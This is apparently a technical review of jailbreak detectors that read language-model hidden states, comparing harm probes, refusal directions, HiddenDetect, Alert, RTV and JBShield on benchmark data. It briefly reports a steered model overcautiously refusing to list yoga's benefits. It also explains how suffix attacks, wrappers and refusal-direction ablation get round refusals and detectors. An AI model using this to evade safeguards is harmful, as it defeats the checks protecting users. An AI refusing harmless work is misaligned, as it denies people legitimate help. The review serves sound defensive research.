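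The next study tested this more directly by having GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful prompts together with Alpaca or Dolly classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewritten prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the phrasing and sentence structure. Most of the false alarms disappeared. The table gives accuracy in percent for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set.

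| Model | Dataset | Original harmful prompts | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

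Wang and colleagues call the cue behind these results an instructional pattern, meaning the phrasing and structure typical of prompts in harmful datasets. The experiment supports this, because the meaning stayed harmless in both versions and only the phrasing changed. The false alarm rate on the first set of rewrites is probably somewhat inflated, because the probes had trained on the original datasets and many rewrites were near copies of prompts they had learned as harmful. The rewriting instructions also asked for replacement words that look or sound like the originals, which produced some odd sentences. One example in the instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes".

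The paraphrasing study covers only harmless prompts, so it cannot rule out that a probe stopped firing on anything in GPT-4o's paraphrasing style. If that happened, the probe's accuracy on harmless paraphrases would rise to 100%, but its recall on harmful ones would fall to zero. Running the probes on harmful prompts paraphrased in the same way would have tested this. It would also have been the closest to a jailbreak test, since persuasion attacks rewrite the request. Latent Guard's poor recall on persuasion attacks is consistent with a dependence on wording, although it reads a different token and uses averages instead of a trained classifier.

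The last study was about trigger words, the words people associate with harmful requests. On XSTest's harmless prompts, such as one about killing a Python process, the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time, more often than any of Doda's probes. The trigger words probably contribute, but XSTest's harmless prompts are also mostly questions, so a probe that fires on questions would raise false alarms whatever words they contained. A control set of harmless questions without trigger words would separate the two effects.

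Trigger words also cause trouble for defenses that don't use probes. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) examines models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. Inserting a single token common in attack data increased false refusals by up to 50%, and accuracy fell by up to 40% on topics outside the defense's training data.

### What the failure says about harm in hidden states

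Wang and colleagues checked several alternative explanations and conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. They tested whether the problem came from reading the last layer, which mainly serves to predict the next token, but probes on the middle layer did little better. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, recall on AdvBench across three models ranged from 32% to 46% at the middle layer and from 34% to 43% at the last layer. Even at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, accuracy on familiar data was between 94% and 98%, so surface cues were evidently enough to separate the datasets.

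Changing the classifier didn't help much either. With Gemma 3 4B, logistic regression and a small neural network both reached 99% on familiar data but fell to 23–30% on the harmless rewrites. Models without instruction tuning gave similar results. Recall on AdvBench was slightly higher than with the instruction-tuned versions for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, and slightly lower for Gemma.

None of these checks changed the training data, which is the more likely cause. In the invented example above, a probe trained on any layer with any reasonable classifier would have relied on sentence form, because form separated the training sets better than harm did. The experiments show that a probe can fail to pick up the harm signal when the training data contain an easier cue, but not that the signal is missing.

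When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts in AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. The models must therefore have represented whether a prompt was harmful somewhere by the time they answered. This information may not have been easy to read at the last token of the prompt, before the question was asked, which is why some later detectors add such a question.

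In a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states, made with principal component analysis, harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites fell into the same region. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that structure matters more than meaning, but the plot is weaker evidence than it looks. Principal component analysis picks the directions along which the hidden states vary most. Harmful and harmless prompts could differ along a direction with less variance, which the plot would leave out but a probe could still use.

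Studies with better training data also found much better transfer. Llorente-Saguer's harmfulness directions and Doda's probes both worked well on unseen datasets of plain requests. These results come from different models and metrics, so they don't directly contradict Wang and colleagues' figures, but they make it hard to blame poor transfer on probing itself.

Wang and colleagues' study is relevant to jailbreaks because it shows that a probe can be highly accurate on familiar data and still have near-zero recall on new data, even when the new data are undisguised harmful requests. They didn't test any jailbreak wrappers, so the study doesn't measure how often a trigger misses a jailbreak.

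### Eighteen datasets instead of two

One response is to train on more data from more sources, so that no single cue is associated with harm in all of them. Fomin did roughly this, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The main probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state at the end of the user's message. For the LODO test, Fomin merged two closely related datasets and left out each of the resulting 17 in turn.

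Ordinary cross-validation looked close to perfect for all four models that Fomin tested this way, and LODO gave much lower scores.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports average gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, with large differences between datasets. The table shows accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B for some of the datasets, each left out in turn.

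| Dataset left out | Contents | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | plain harmful requests | 90.8 |
| HarmBench | harmful requests, some with added context | 42.8 |
| WildJailbreak | mostly role-play and similar jailbreaks | 78.6 |
| Yanismiraoui | jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8 |
| InjecAgent | malicious instructions in tool outputs | 98.9 |
| BIPIA | mostly malicious instructions in e-mails, code and tables | 63.1 |
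| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 79.4 |
| Enron | harmless e-mails | 82.6 |
| Dolly | harmless instructions and questions | 99.6 |

Results can differ more between two datasets of the same attack type than between attack types. AdvBench and HarmBench are 48 points apart, and the two jailbreak sets are 23 points apart. Results also vary by model, as the probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks on Llama 3.1 8B but none on Qwen 3.5 2B. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe that works on one set of jailbreaks, or on one model, will work on another.

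Broader training data did help. On the same Llama model, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 42% of AdvBench at best, compared with 90.8% for Fomin's. Some of this improvement came from HarmBench, a similar dataset that stayed in training. When Fomin left out both datasets, accuracy on the pair fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Fomin found that their hidden states lie unusually close together, so training on one helped the probe recognize the other.

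Leaving out both jailbreak datasets lowered accuracy only from 70.8% to 69.8%. The probe may transfer from other attack types to jailbreaks, or it may still have been trained on some jailbreaks. Two of the four datasets that Fomin lists as mixed, Jayavibhav and Qualifire, also contain jailbreaks but don't belong to the category that was left out. If they stayed in training, the result is weak evidence about how the probe performs on unseen jailbreaks.

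Fomin also compared the Llama probe with three text-based detectors: PromptGuard 2, a small classifier from Meta; Llama Guard 3, the larger classifier described earlier; and Llama 3.1 8B itself, asked to judge the prompt. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold to match the detector's false-positive rate on harmless datasets. The figures are percentages.

| False-positive rate | Detector | Plain harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught |
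|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | PromptGuard 2 | 36.7 | 48.5 |
| 0.4 | Probe | 45.8 | 20.4 |
| 3.0 | Llama Guard 3 | 97.4 | 28.9 |
| 3.0 | Probe | 63.9 | 55.6 |
| 4.4 | Llama as judge | 85.8 | 60.0 |
| 4.4 | Probe | 67.0 | 62.7 |

The probe's AUROC of 0.912 covers all attack types together. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the probe catches about one in five jailbreaks from a dataset it wasn't trained on. At a false-positive rate of 3%, it catches more jailbreaks than Llama Guard 3 but far fewer plain harmful requests.

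A developer would also struggle to choose the probe's probability threshold in advance. Among the datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, the best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.73. For all held-out predictions combined, it was 0.01, far below the usual 0.5, because many attacks from unfamiliar datasets received very low scores.

### Do dataset shortcuts explain the gap?

Fomin suspected that the probes were recognizing datasets instead of attacks. A classifier trained on the same hidden states could identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so in these the dataset determines the label. A probe can use this shortcut under ordinary cross-validation but not under LODO, where the test dataset is absent from training.

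Single-label datasets don't fully explain the gap in accuracy. Six datasets contain both malicious and harmless prompts. Excluding BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, the gap on the other five was still 12.5 points.

To find individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Each feature ideally stands for one recognizable concept. Fomin trained a probe on these features and then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. The retention of feature j is

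r_j = min over i of [w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j]

where w_j is the feature's weight in the full probe and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. A retention near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a dataset shortcut if its retention fell below 0.5, so that at least half of its weight depended on a single dataset.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama 3.1 8B and 22 on Gemma 3 27B. The count depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it ranged from 14% to 56% of the 50 features as the cutoff moved from 0.3 to 0.7. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active about as often on harmless prompts as on malicious ones. The other six were clearly more active on malicious prompts, so anyone who checked only that could mistake them for real signs of an attack. One of these six lost 97% of its weight when Fomin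 left out a single dataset.

Removing the 14 shortcut features barely changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets under LODO, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the gap, and attributes the result to other features that carry similar information and can replace the removed ones.

Fomin also tried to remove dataset identity from the hidden states more thoroughly, by deleting the 16 directions that best predict which dataset a prompt came from. LODO accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. Accuracy on individual datasets changed much more, rising by 21.4 points on a set of e-mail injections and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The directions that identify datasets apparently also carry some of the information that identifies attacks, so a developer can't simply delete them.

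Six other standard remedies, including reweighting the training prompts and training the probe not to recognize which dataset a prompt came from, also failed to close the gap. The seven remedies changed LODO accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

These results leave two explanations open. The probes may depend on dataset identity in a form too spread out for these methods to remove. Or a new dataset may contain attacks that really are unlike anything in training, which even a probe with no shortcuts would miss. Wang and colleagues' rewriting experiments are better evidence that wording can mislead a probe, because they changed the wording and kept the meaning harmless, but each of their probes was trained on only two datasets. Nobody has run a similar controlled test on a probe trained with data as varied as Fomin's.

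## Triggers that look for refusal

A refusal trigger measures how strongly a prompt pushes the model towards refusing and fires when the push is strong. Refusal is easier to check than harm, because researchers can change the hidden states and see whether the model starts or stops refusing.

### The refusal direction

The refusal direction r is a difference of means, like the harmfulness direction.

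In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a refusal direction for each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged the hidden states for each set of instructions at every layer and at each chat-template token after the instruction. The differences between the two sets' averages gave many candidate directions per model, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate validation set.

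To remove a direction, they subtracted its part of the hidden state at every layer and token:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Here r̂ is r divided by its length. After this change, the models mostly stopped refusing 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. When the researchers instead added r at one layer, the models refused harmless requests from Alpaca. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

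These tests show that r controls refusal, but not what else it represents. Arditi and colleagues say it could stand for something like "harm" or "danger". Later work by Zhao and colleagues suggests that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, strongest at different tokens.

A trigger can turn r into a score by taking the cosine similarity between r and the hidden state:

s = cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

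The score s runs from −1 to 1, and the trigger fires if s is above a threshold τ. Developers must also choose which token to read. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reads the last token of the prompt in Qwen3 8B but the fifth from the end in Llama 3.1 8B. It also computes r differently, as the average for prompts the model refused minus the average for prompts it answered, so r depends on the model's behaviour instead of a dataset's labels.

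Later work has found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ. Safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble refusals made because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. A trigger that measures one direction may therefore miss part of the signal.

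### Why successful jailbreaks score low

Suppose a model refuses whenever s is above some value c. If the trigger's threshold τ is at or above c, the trigger fires only on prompts the model would refuse anyway. If τ is below c, the trigger adds protection only for prompts with scores between τ and c. A successful jailbreak scores below c, because otherwise the model would have refused it. The trigger works only if successful jailbreaks score higher than harmless prompts, which is not guaranteed.

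A refusal trigger can look better than it is on a test set with many failed attacks, because the model refuses those attacks and so they get high trigger scores. A fair test needs attacks that work on the model.

Optimized suffixes are the best-studied case. Arditi and colleagues found one suffix that reliably stopped Qwen 1.8B Chat from refusing and added it to 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refuses. At the last token, the hidden state's cosine similarity with r was high for the instructions alone and with a random suffix of the same length. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions. A trigger that uses this similarity would miss these attacks unless it also fired on many harmless prompts.

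Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens. The researchers then found that the eight heads that contribute most to r at the last token normally read from the harmful instruction, but read mostly from the adversarial suffix when it is present. The analysis covers only one model and one suffix. Arditi and colleagues also note that Zou and colleagues had earlier found that suffixes have little effect on the representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be right if harm and refusal are separate signals.

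The refusal signal may still be readable earlier in the prompt. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang et al., 2026) used pairs of prompts that differed in one key term, such as "bomb" and "cake". It copied hidden states from the harmful run into the harmless one and checked whether the model then refused. Across 40 pairs, copying had the strongest effect in the middle layers, at the tokens just after the harmful term. The effect faded at later tokens and recovered only partly at the last one.

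A suffix can't change the hidden states of tokens that come before it, because each hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones. A detector that reads the hidden states of the request's tokens can therefore still use whatever signal they contain. Role-play templates and other wrappers that come before the request can change those hidden states.

Hu and colleagues compared a linear probe with their own detector, which reads several layers across the whole prompt. Neither was trained on the test attacks, and both used a threshold that gave a 10% false positive rate on XSTest. The probe caught 93% to 99% of plain harmful requests on three models, but only 64% to 83% of GCG attacks, while their detector caught 85% to 97% of the GCG attacks.

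### HiddenDetect: refusal words in the middle layers

HiddenDetect looks for the refusal signal at other layers instead of other tokens. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) designed it for models that accept images as well as text, and it needs no classifier training.

The researchers begin with a list of common refusal words, such as "sorry" and "unable", taken from the model's answers to harmful prompts. They then multiply the last token's hidden state at each layer by the model's unembedding matrix, which normally turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They add any refusal-related token among the five highest-scoring to the list, and repeat this until few new ones appear.

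HiddenDetect's published list has 20 entries. Some are words of apology, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", but many others describe harm, including "illegal", "criminal", "dangerous" and "deadly". HiddenDetect therefore measures a mixture of refusal and harm, which may help it detect jailbreaks that mainly suppress refusal.

The refusal vector r has one number per vocabulary token, 1 for each word on the list and 0 for the rest. This is a different vector from Arditi and colleagues' r, which is an average difference between hidden states. For each layer l, HiddenDetect computes

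F_l = cos(W h_l, r)

where W is the unembedding matrix and h_l is the last token's hidden state.

To choose layers, the researchers average F_l over a few unsafe prompts and subtract its average over a few safe ones. They use the range from the first to the last layer where this gap is larger than at the final layer. In LLaVA 1.6 7B, the range is layers 16 to 29. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which uses HiddenDetect as a baseline, gives just one layer each for Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM.

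The final score is the area under the curve of F_l over the chosen layers, from the trapezoidal rule:

s = Σ (F_l + F_(l+1)) / 2

The sum runs over neighbouring pairs of chosen layers. A prompt that produces a moderate refusal signal over many layers can therefore score as high as one that produces a strong signal over a few.

The middle layers matter because jailbreaks weaken and delay the refusal signal. Jiang and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts had lower refusal scores in the early and middle layers than direct versions of the same requests, and that the scores peaked later. Prompts with later peaks succeeded more often. At the final layer, many malicious prompts scored lower than harmless ones. On one attack that puts text inside images, using only the chosen layers gave an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.64 using all layers.

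The table gives AUROC for the main test. XSTest contains plain unsafe prompts and FigTxt contains text jailbreaks. MM-SafetyBench contains several kinds of attack, most of which use images, and in FigImg the harmful text is in an image.

| Model | XSTest | FigTxt | MM-SafetyBench | FigImg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 |

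These results don't come from a strict held-out attack test, because several of the unsafe prompts that the researchers used to choose layers have the same format as the test attacks, with a text prompt that refers to harmful wording in an image. The harmless examples for the image attacks came from MM-Vet, a set of ordinary questions about images, which are easy to tell apart from attacks.

HiddenDetect did much worse in other researchers' tests. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) measured its recall at a 1% false positive rate on six attacks. Its average recall across the attacks was 26.5%, 13.5% and 12.4% on the three models tested. On the first model, recall was 86.5% on one attack and less than 1% on three others. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* measured an AUROC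 of 0.759 on InternVL3 8B, using a benchmark designed to be difficult.

### Alert: reading an early layer

*Alert* (2026) takes the search for an undisturbed signal further by reading the fourth layer. It has no refusal vector and is closer to a harm probe, because Lin, Li and colleagues train it only on harmless prompts and plain harmful requests. They then test it on jailbreaks. They call this setting zero-shot detection.

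Alert strengthens the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in three steps, which the researchers call amplification. The first is the choice of layer. They compared the distributions of hidden states for harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts at every layer of Llama 3 8B and found the largest differences at the third and fourth.

The next step replaces the hidden state with two vectors from inside the layer. A layer's small neural network computes

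output = c ⊙ g

where c and g are two separate transformations of the same input and ⊙ multiplies them number by number. The researchers call c the context features and g the gating features. For each position i in these vectors, they measured how far other prompts lie from harmful ones:

RD(i) = |average for other prompts − average for harmful prompts| / standard deviation for harmful prompts

A position is useful if its RD is high for harmless prompts and low for jailbreaks, because a low RD means the jailbreak still looks harmful there. Both c and g had many such positions, while the ordinary hidden state had almost none. The useful positions in c and g rarely coincided, so multiplying the two vectors weakens the signal in each. Alert instead trains a classifier on each vector and averages their outputs.

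Averaging over a whole prompt lets a long jailbreak template outweigh the request. In its last step, Alert therefore gives more weight to tokens whose features lie close to the averages for the training prompts, so strange or garbled tokens count for less.

On AutoDAN attacks against Llama 3, a classifier on the fourth layer's hidden states was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing on a balanced test set. Switching to c and g raised accuracy to 94%, and weighting the tokens raised it to 98%.

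The main test used three attacks: AutoDAN, an optimization method named Adaptive Attack, and CodeChameleon, which rewrites a request as a programming task. Despite its name, the researchers didn't optimize Adaptive Attack against Alert. The attacks succeeded on 77% to 100% of prompts, so failed attempts can't explain much of the result.

Lin and colleagues report accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The table gives the percentages of attacks Alert missed and of harmless prompts it flagged, calculated from those two figures and pooled over requests from AdvBench, XSTest and StrongREJECT.

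| Model | AutoDAN caught | Adaptive Attack caught | CodeChameleon caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 83 | 100 | 99 | 13 |
| Mistral 7B | 90 | 100 | 100 | 7 |

Alert did worst on Vicuna with XSTest requests, where it caught 65% of AutoDAN attacks and flagged 28% of harmless prompts. The researchers had used AutoDAN to choose the fourth layer, so only the other two attacks were completely new to the detector.

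Lin and colleagues matched their harmless test prompts to the harmful requests in structure and topic, but put none of them in a jailbreak wrapper. This controls for wording but not for the wrapper. Doda's test also lacked wrapped harmless prompts. Wrappers can cause many false alarms. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a detector trained only on unwrapped prompts fired on 78% of harmless but provocative prompts inside a jailbreak template. After wrapped harmless prompts were added to the training data, that rate fell to zero, and the detector still caught all the harmful prompts.

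### Representation Trajectory Verification

HiddenDetect and Alert both look for a place where jailbreaks still resemble harmful requests. Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), the detector Derya and Sunar (2026) propose in *Revisiting JBShield*, instead looks for prompts that resemble neither harmful nor harmless ones. They designed it after finding that a suffix attack could evade JBShield.

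For each prompt, RTV computes the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama 3 8B, for each of the last five tokens. These 15 numbers form the prompt's profile f. The researchers computed a separate refusal direction for each layer from 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca.

RTV then measures how unusual the profile is, using the Mahalanobis distance. This is the distance from the centre of a group, adjusted for how widely the group spreads in each direction:

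d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here μ is the group's average profile, and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each of the 15 numbers varies and how they vary together. A gap of a given size counts for more in a direction where the group hardly varies. RTV computes this distance to the harmless group and to the harmful group and keeps the smaller one:

M = min(d_harmless, d_harmful)

The trigger fires if M is above a threshold, which Derya and Sunar set so that 5% of the calibration prompts would exceed it. The calibration prompts include no jailbreaks.

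Two numbers are enough to show why this can work better than a single threshold. Suppose that a prompt has one refusal score from a middle layer and one from a late layer. For harmless prompts both average 0, and for plain harmful requests both average 6. In each group the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so the two layers nearly always agree. If a and b are a prompt's gaps from a group's averages, then

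d² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 95% of each group lies within a distance of 2.45. The table uses invented jailbreaks to compare an outlier rule that uses this cutoff with a simple rule that fires when the average score is above 3.

| Prompt | Middle layer | Late layer | Distance to nearer group | Simple rule fires | Outlier rule fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
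| Typical harmless prompt | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | no | no |
| Typical plain harmful request | 6 | 6 | 0.0 | yes | no |
| Jailbreak with weakened refusal | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | no | yes |
| Jailbreak where the layers disagree | −1 | 2 | 6.7 | no | yes |
| Jailbreak that looks nearly harmless | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | no | no |

The simple rule misses all three jailbreaks. Lowering its threshold would catch the first, but the second has an average score of only 0.5, which many harmless prompts exceed. The second jailbreak's scores at the two layers are −1 and 2. Neither is very unusual for a harmless prompt, but the combination is, because the two scores are usually similar. The outlier rule can't catch the third jailbreak, whose scores are well inside the harmless group.

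The outlier rule also ignores plain harmful requests. RTV does the same by design, since harmful requests are one of its two reference groups. It leaves them to the model's refusal training, so a defense that uses RTV as a trigger would give no extra protection when that training fails on them.

Derya and Sunar's own suffix attack scored much like the two jailbreaks that the outlier rule catches. Its scores were near zero at layer 18, between those of harmless and harmful prompts, and moved towards the harmful group by layer 32. RTV detected the attack with an AUROC of 0.995, catching all 164 prompts at a 5% false positive rate and 81% at 1%.

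Most of this success doesn't depend on comparing layers. With layer 18 alone, RTV caught 98% of the attack prompts and reached an AUROC of 0.992. With the last token alone, at all three layers, it caught 93%. A suffix is usually longer than five tokens, so all five positions RTV uses fall within or after it, and it can affect all of them. This casts doubt on Derya and Sunar's argument that the earlier positions help because the suffix affects them less directly. Attacks optimized against RTV itself still succeeded on a small share of prompts.

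Derya and Sunar also ran RTV, without recalibrating it, on nine standard attacks with 50 prompts each. It caught every prompt from five of them: SAA, DrAttack, Zulu translations, Base64 and Puzzler, which hints at the request through indirect clues. It also caught 96% of jailbreaks that users had written and shared. Recall was lower on GCG (88%), AutoDAN (72%) and PAIR (58%). With only 50 prompts per attack, the figures for AutoDAN and PAIR could be off by more than ten points.

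The 0.995 doesn't hold for all suffix attacks, since RTV missed about one in eight GCG prompts. PAIR is the real attack that corresponds to the last row of the table, and Derya and Sunar say recall on it is low because its profiles are close to those of harmless prompts. RTV cannot flag such a prompt without also flagging harmless ones.

An outlier rule can also flag harmless prompts that are unusual. Derya and Sunar tested false alarms only on everyday instructions from Alpaca, which also supplied the harmless calibration prompts, and RTV flagged 7 of 100. Questions about medicines, weapons or computer security may fall between the two groups, because the model partly leans towards refusing them. Harmless requests in Zulu, in Base64 or inside a role-play template may fall outside both groups because the calibration data contain nothing like them. This may also be why RTV caught every Zulu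 and Base64 attack.

Adding unusual harmless prompts to the calibration set would reduce false alarms, but it would also spread the harmless group more widely. Distances to that group would shrink, and some jailbreaks that RTV now catches would fall within the threshold. Derya and Sunar suggest recalibrating as users' prompts change, but they haven't measured how much this would reduce detection.

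## JBShield's two signals, one for harm and one for the jailbreak

JBShield (Zhang et al., USENIX Security 2025) flags a prompt only if it detects two signals, one for harm and one for the jailbreak itself. The first, called the toxic concept, is a harmfulness direction like those described earlier, fitted on plain harmful requests and harmless prompts. The second, called the jailbreak concept, is the direction that separates jailbreak prompts from plain harmful requests.

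A plain harmful request should set off only the harm check, and JBShield leaves it to the model's refusal training. A harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper should set off only the jailbreak check, so it passes. Everyday harmless prompts should pass too, because they shouldn't set off the harm check.

Of JBShield's two checks, one for harm and one for jailbreaks, only the jailbreak check needs jailbreaks in its training data. JBShield's performance on a new attack family therefore depends largely on whether a jailbreak concept fitted on one attack also appears in others.

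### Computing the two directions

The procedure starts with N harmful and N harmless prompts, which Zhang and colleagues pair at random. Ideally, the two prompts in a pair would differ only in harm, but real datasets rarely contain such pairs. For each pair i, the researchers subtract one hidden state from the other, both taken at the last token and the same layer:

d_i = h(harmful prompt i) − h(harmless prompt i)

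These differences become the rows of a matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of breaking a matrix into simpler parts, then finds the vector v of length 1 that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ (d_i · v)²

JBShield keeps only this first vector, v, so the decomposition is rank-1. If every pair differed in the same way, v would point in the same direction as the difference of means. Real pairs also differ in topic and wording. A difference that points one way in half of the pairs and the opposite way in the other half cancels out in an average, but not in a sum of squares. So v captures harm only if harm changes the hidden state more than any of these other differences do.

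JBShield finds the jailbreak concept with the same procedure, replacing the harmful prompts with jailbreak prompts and the harmless ones with plain harmful requests. It ends up with two vectors, v_t for the toxic concept and v_j for the jailbreak concept.

Each vector comes from its own layer. For every layer, the researchers compute the average cosine similarity between the paired hidden states:

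S = (1/N) Σ cos(h(harmful prompt i), h(harmless prompt i))

JBShield takes v_t from the layer where S is lowest, since the two groups look least alike there. It chooses the layer for v_j in the same way, comparing jailbreak prompts with plain harmful requests.

### Scoring a new prompt

To score a prompt x, JBShield subtracts an average hidden state from the prompt's own and compares the result with each direction:

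s_t = cos(h_t(x) − μ_harmless, v_t)

s_j = cos(h_j(x) − μ_harmful, v_j)

Here h_t(x) and h_j(x) are the prompt's last-token hidden states at the two chosen layers, and the two μ terms are averages over the calibration prompts. The published algorithm also runs SVD on these differences, but SVD on a single row only scales it to length 1 and may flip its sign.

JBShield fires if s_t ≥ T_t and s_j ≥ T_j. The researchers set both thresholds with Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

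J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

JBShield sets the thresholds T_t and T_j at the values with the highest J, which is the share of positives above the threshold minus the share of negatives above it. For T_t, the positives are harmful calibration prompts and the negatives are harmless ones. If 28 of 30 harmful prompts and 1 of 30 harmless ones are above a threshold, J is 0.93 − 0.03 = 0.90. For T_j, the positives are jailbreak prompts and the negatives are plain harmful requests.

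Youden's J gives a one-point rise in false alarms the same weight as a one-point drop in recall. That suits a balanced test but not ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare. When the two calibration groups don't overlap, every threshold in the gap between them has a J of 1, so the calibration data don't determine which of those thresholds to use.

No harmless prompts go into T_j, so the jailbreak check may fire on many of them, especially if v_j reflects the model's tendency to comply, because models comply with harmless prompts too. The harm check then has to stop these false alarms.

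A wrapper can also lower a cosine score without changing the weighted sum w · h. Suppose a harmful request moves the hidden state 3 units along v_t, so s_t = 1. A wrapper then moves it another 4 units at right angles to v_t. The weighted sum stays at 3, but the cosine falls to 3/√(3² + 4²) = 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 would catch the plain request and miss the wrapped one, even though both move the hidden state 3 units along v_t.

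### What the jailbreak concepts contain

Zhang and colleagues used the model's output embedding matrix to translate each direction into words, much as HiddenDetect does with hidden states, and listed the highest-scoring tokens. The table shows words from the jailbreak concept's lists, without repeats and fragments.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | yes, sure, subject | sure, of | as, when, what |
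| DrAttack | sure, response | example, question, answer | sure |
| AutoDAN | character, persona, imagined | character, list | here, as |
| Base64 | decode, interpretation, received | base, decode | base, accounts |
| Zulu | translate, chant | Ubuntu, translated, African | looks, another |
| GCG | chant, subject | sure, start | accessible |

On Mistral, the words associated with the jailbreak direction express agreement for PAIR and DrAttack, relate to fictional characters for AutoDAN, and relate to decoding for Base64. The researchers interpret these as different ways of overriding the model's caution. The same lists would also be expected if the direction mainly captured the wrapper's style. Prompts from a single attack method tend to share a style that plain requests lack, and the calculation cannot separate that style from whatever makes the model comply.

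The Llama 3 lists contain few meaningful words, so they don't strongly support either interpretation. A few top-scoring tokens are also only a rough summary of a vector with thousands of numbers.

The researchers also computed a separate toxic concept for each attack by comparing its jailbreak prompts with harmless ones. On Mistral, the words for GCG's concept were "caution", "warning" and "disclaimer", nearly the same as for plain harmful requests. They conclude that models recognize the harm in jailbreak prompts. The evidence is good for GCG and PAIR but weaker for the other attacks. Mistral's list for Puzzler contains no word about danger, and its list for SAA includes both "sure" and "sorry".

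### The ceiling on recall

A rule that needs both checks to fire can't catch more attacks than the weaker check does. If the harm check fires on a share a of a new attack family, and the jailbreak check on a share b, the share c that sets off both must satisfy

a + b − 1 ≤ c ≤ min(a, b)

The upper limit applies when the stronger check fires on everything the weaker one catches. The lower limit applies when no attack escapes both checks, so their misses add up. Suppose the harm check fires on 95% of a new attack family and the jailbreak check on 70%. Requiring both to fire catches between 65% and 70% of the attacks, or 66.5% if the misses are independent, compared with 95% for the harm check alone.

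| Harm check fires on | Jailbreak check fires on | Both fire on at least | Both fire on at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% | 70% |
| 95% | 40% | 35% | 40% |
| 70% | 70% | 40% | 70% |

The loss is likely to be largest on new attack families, which are unlike those used to build the jailbreak check. Lowering T_j would catch some of the missed attacks, but if T_j is too low, the jailbreak check flags every prompt and detection depends on the harm check alone.

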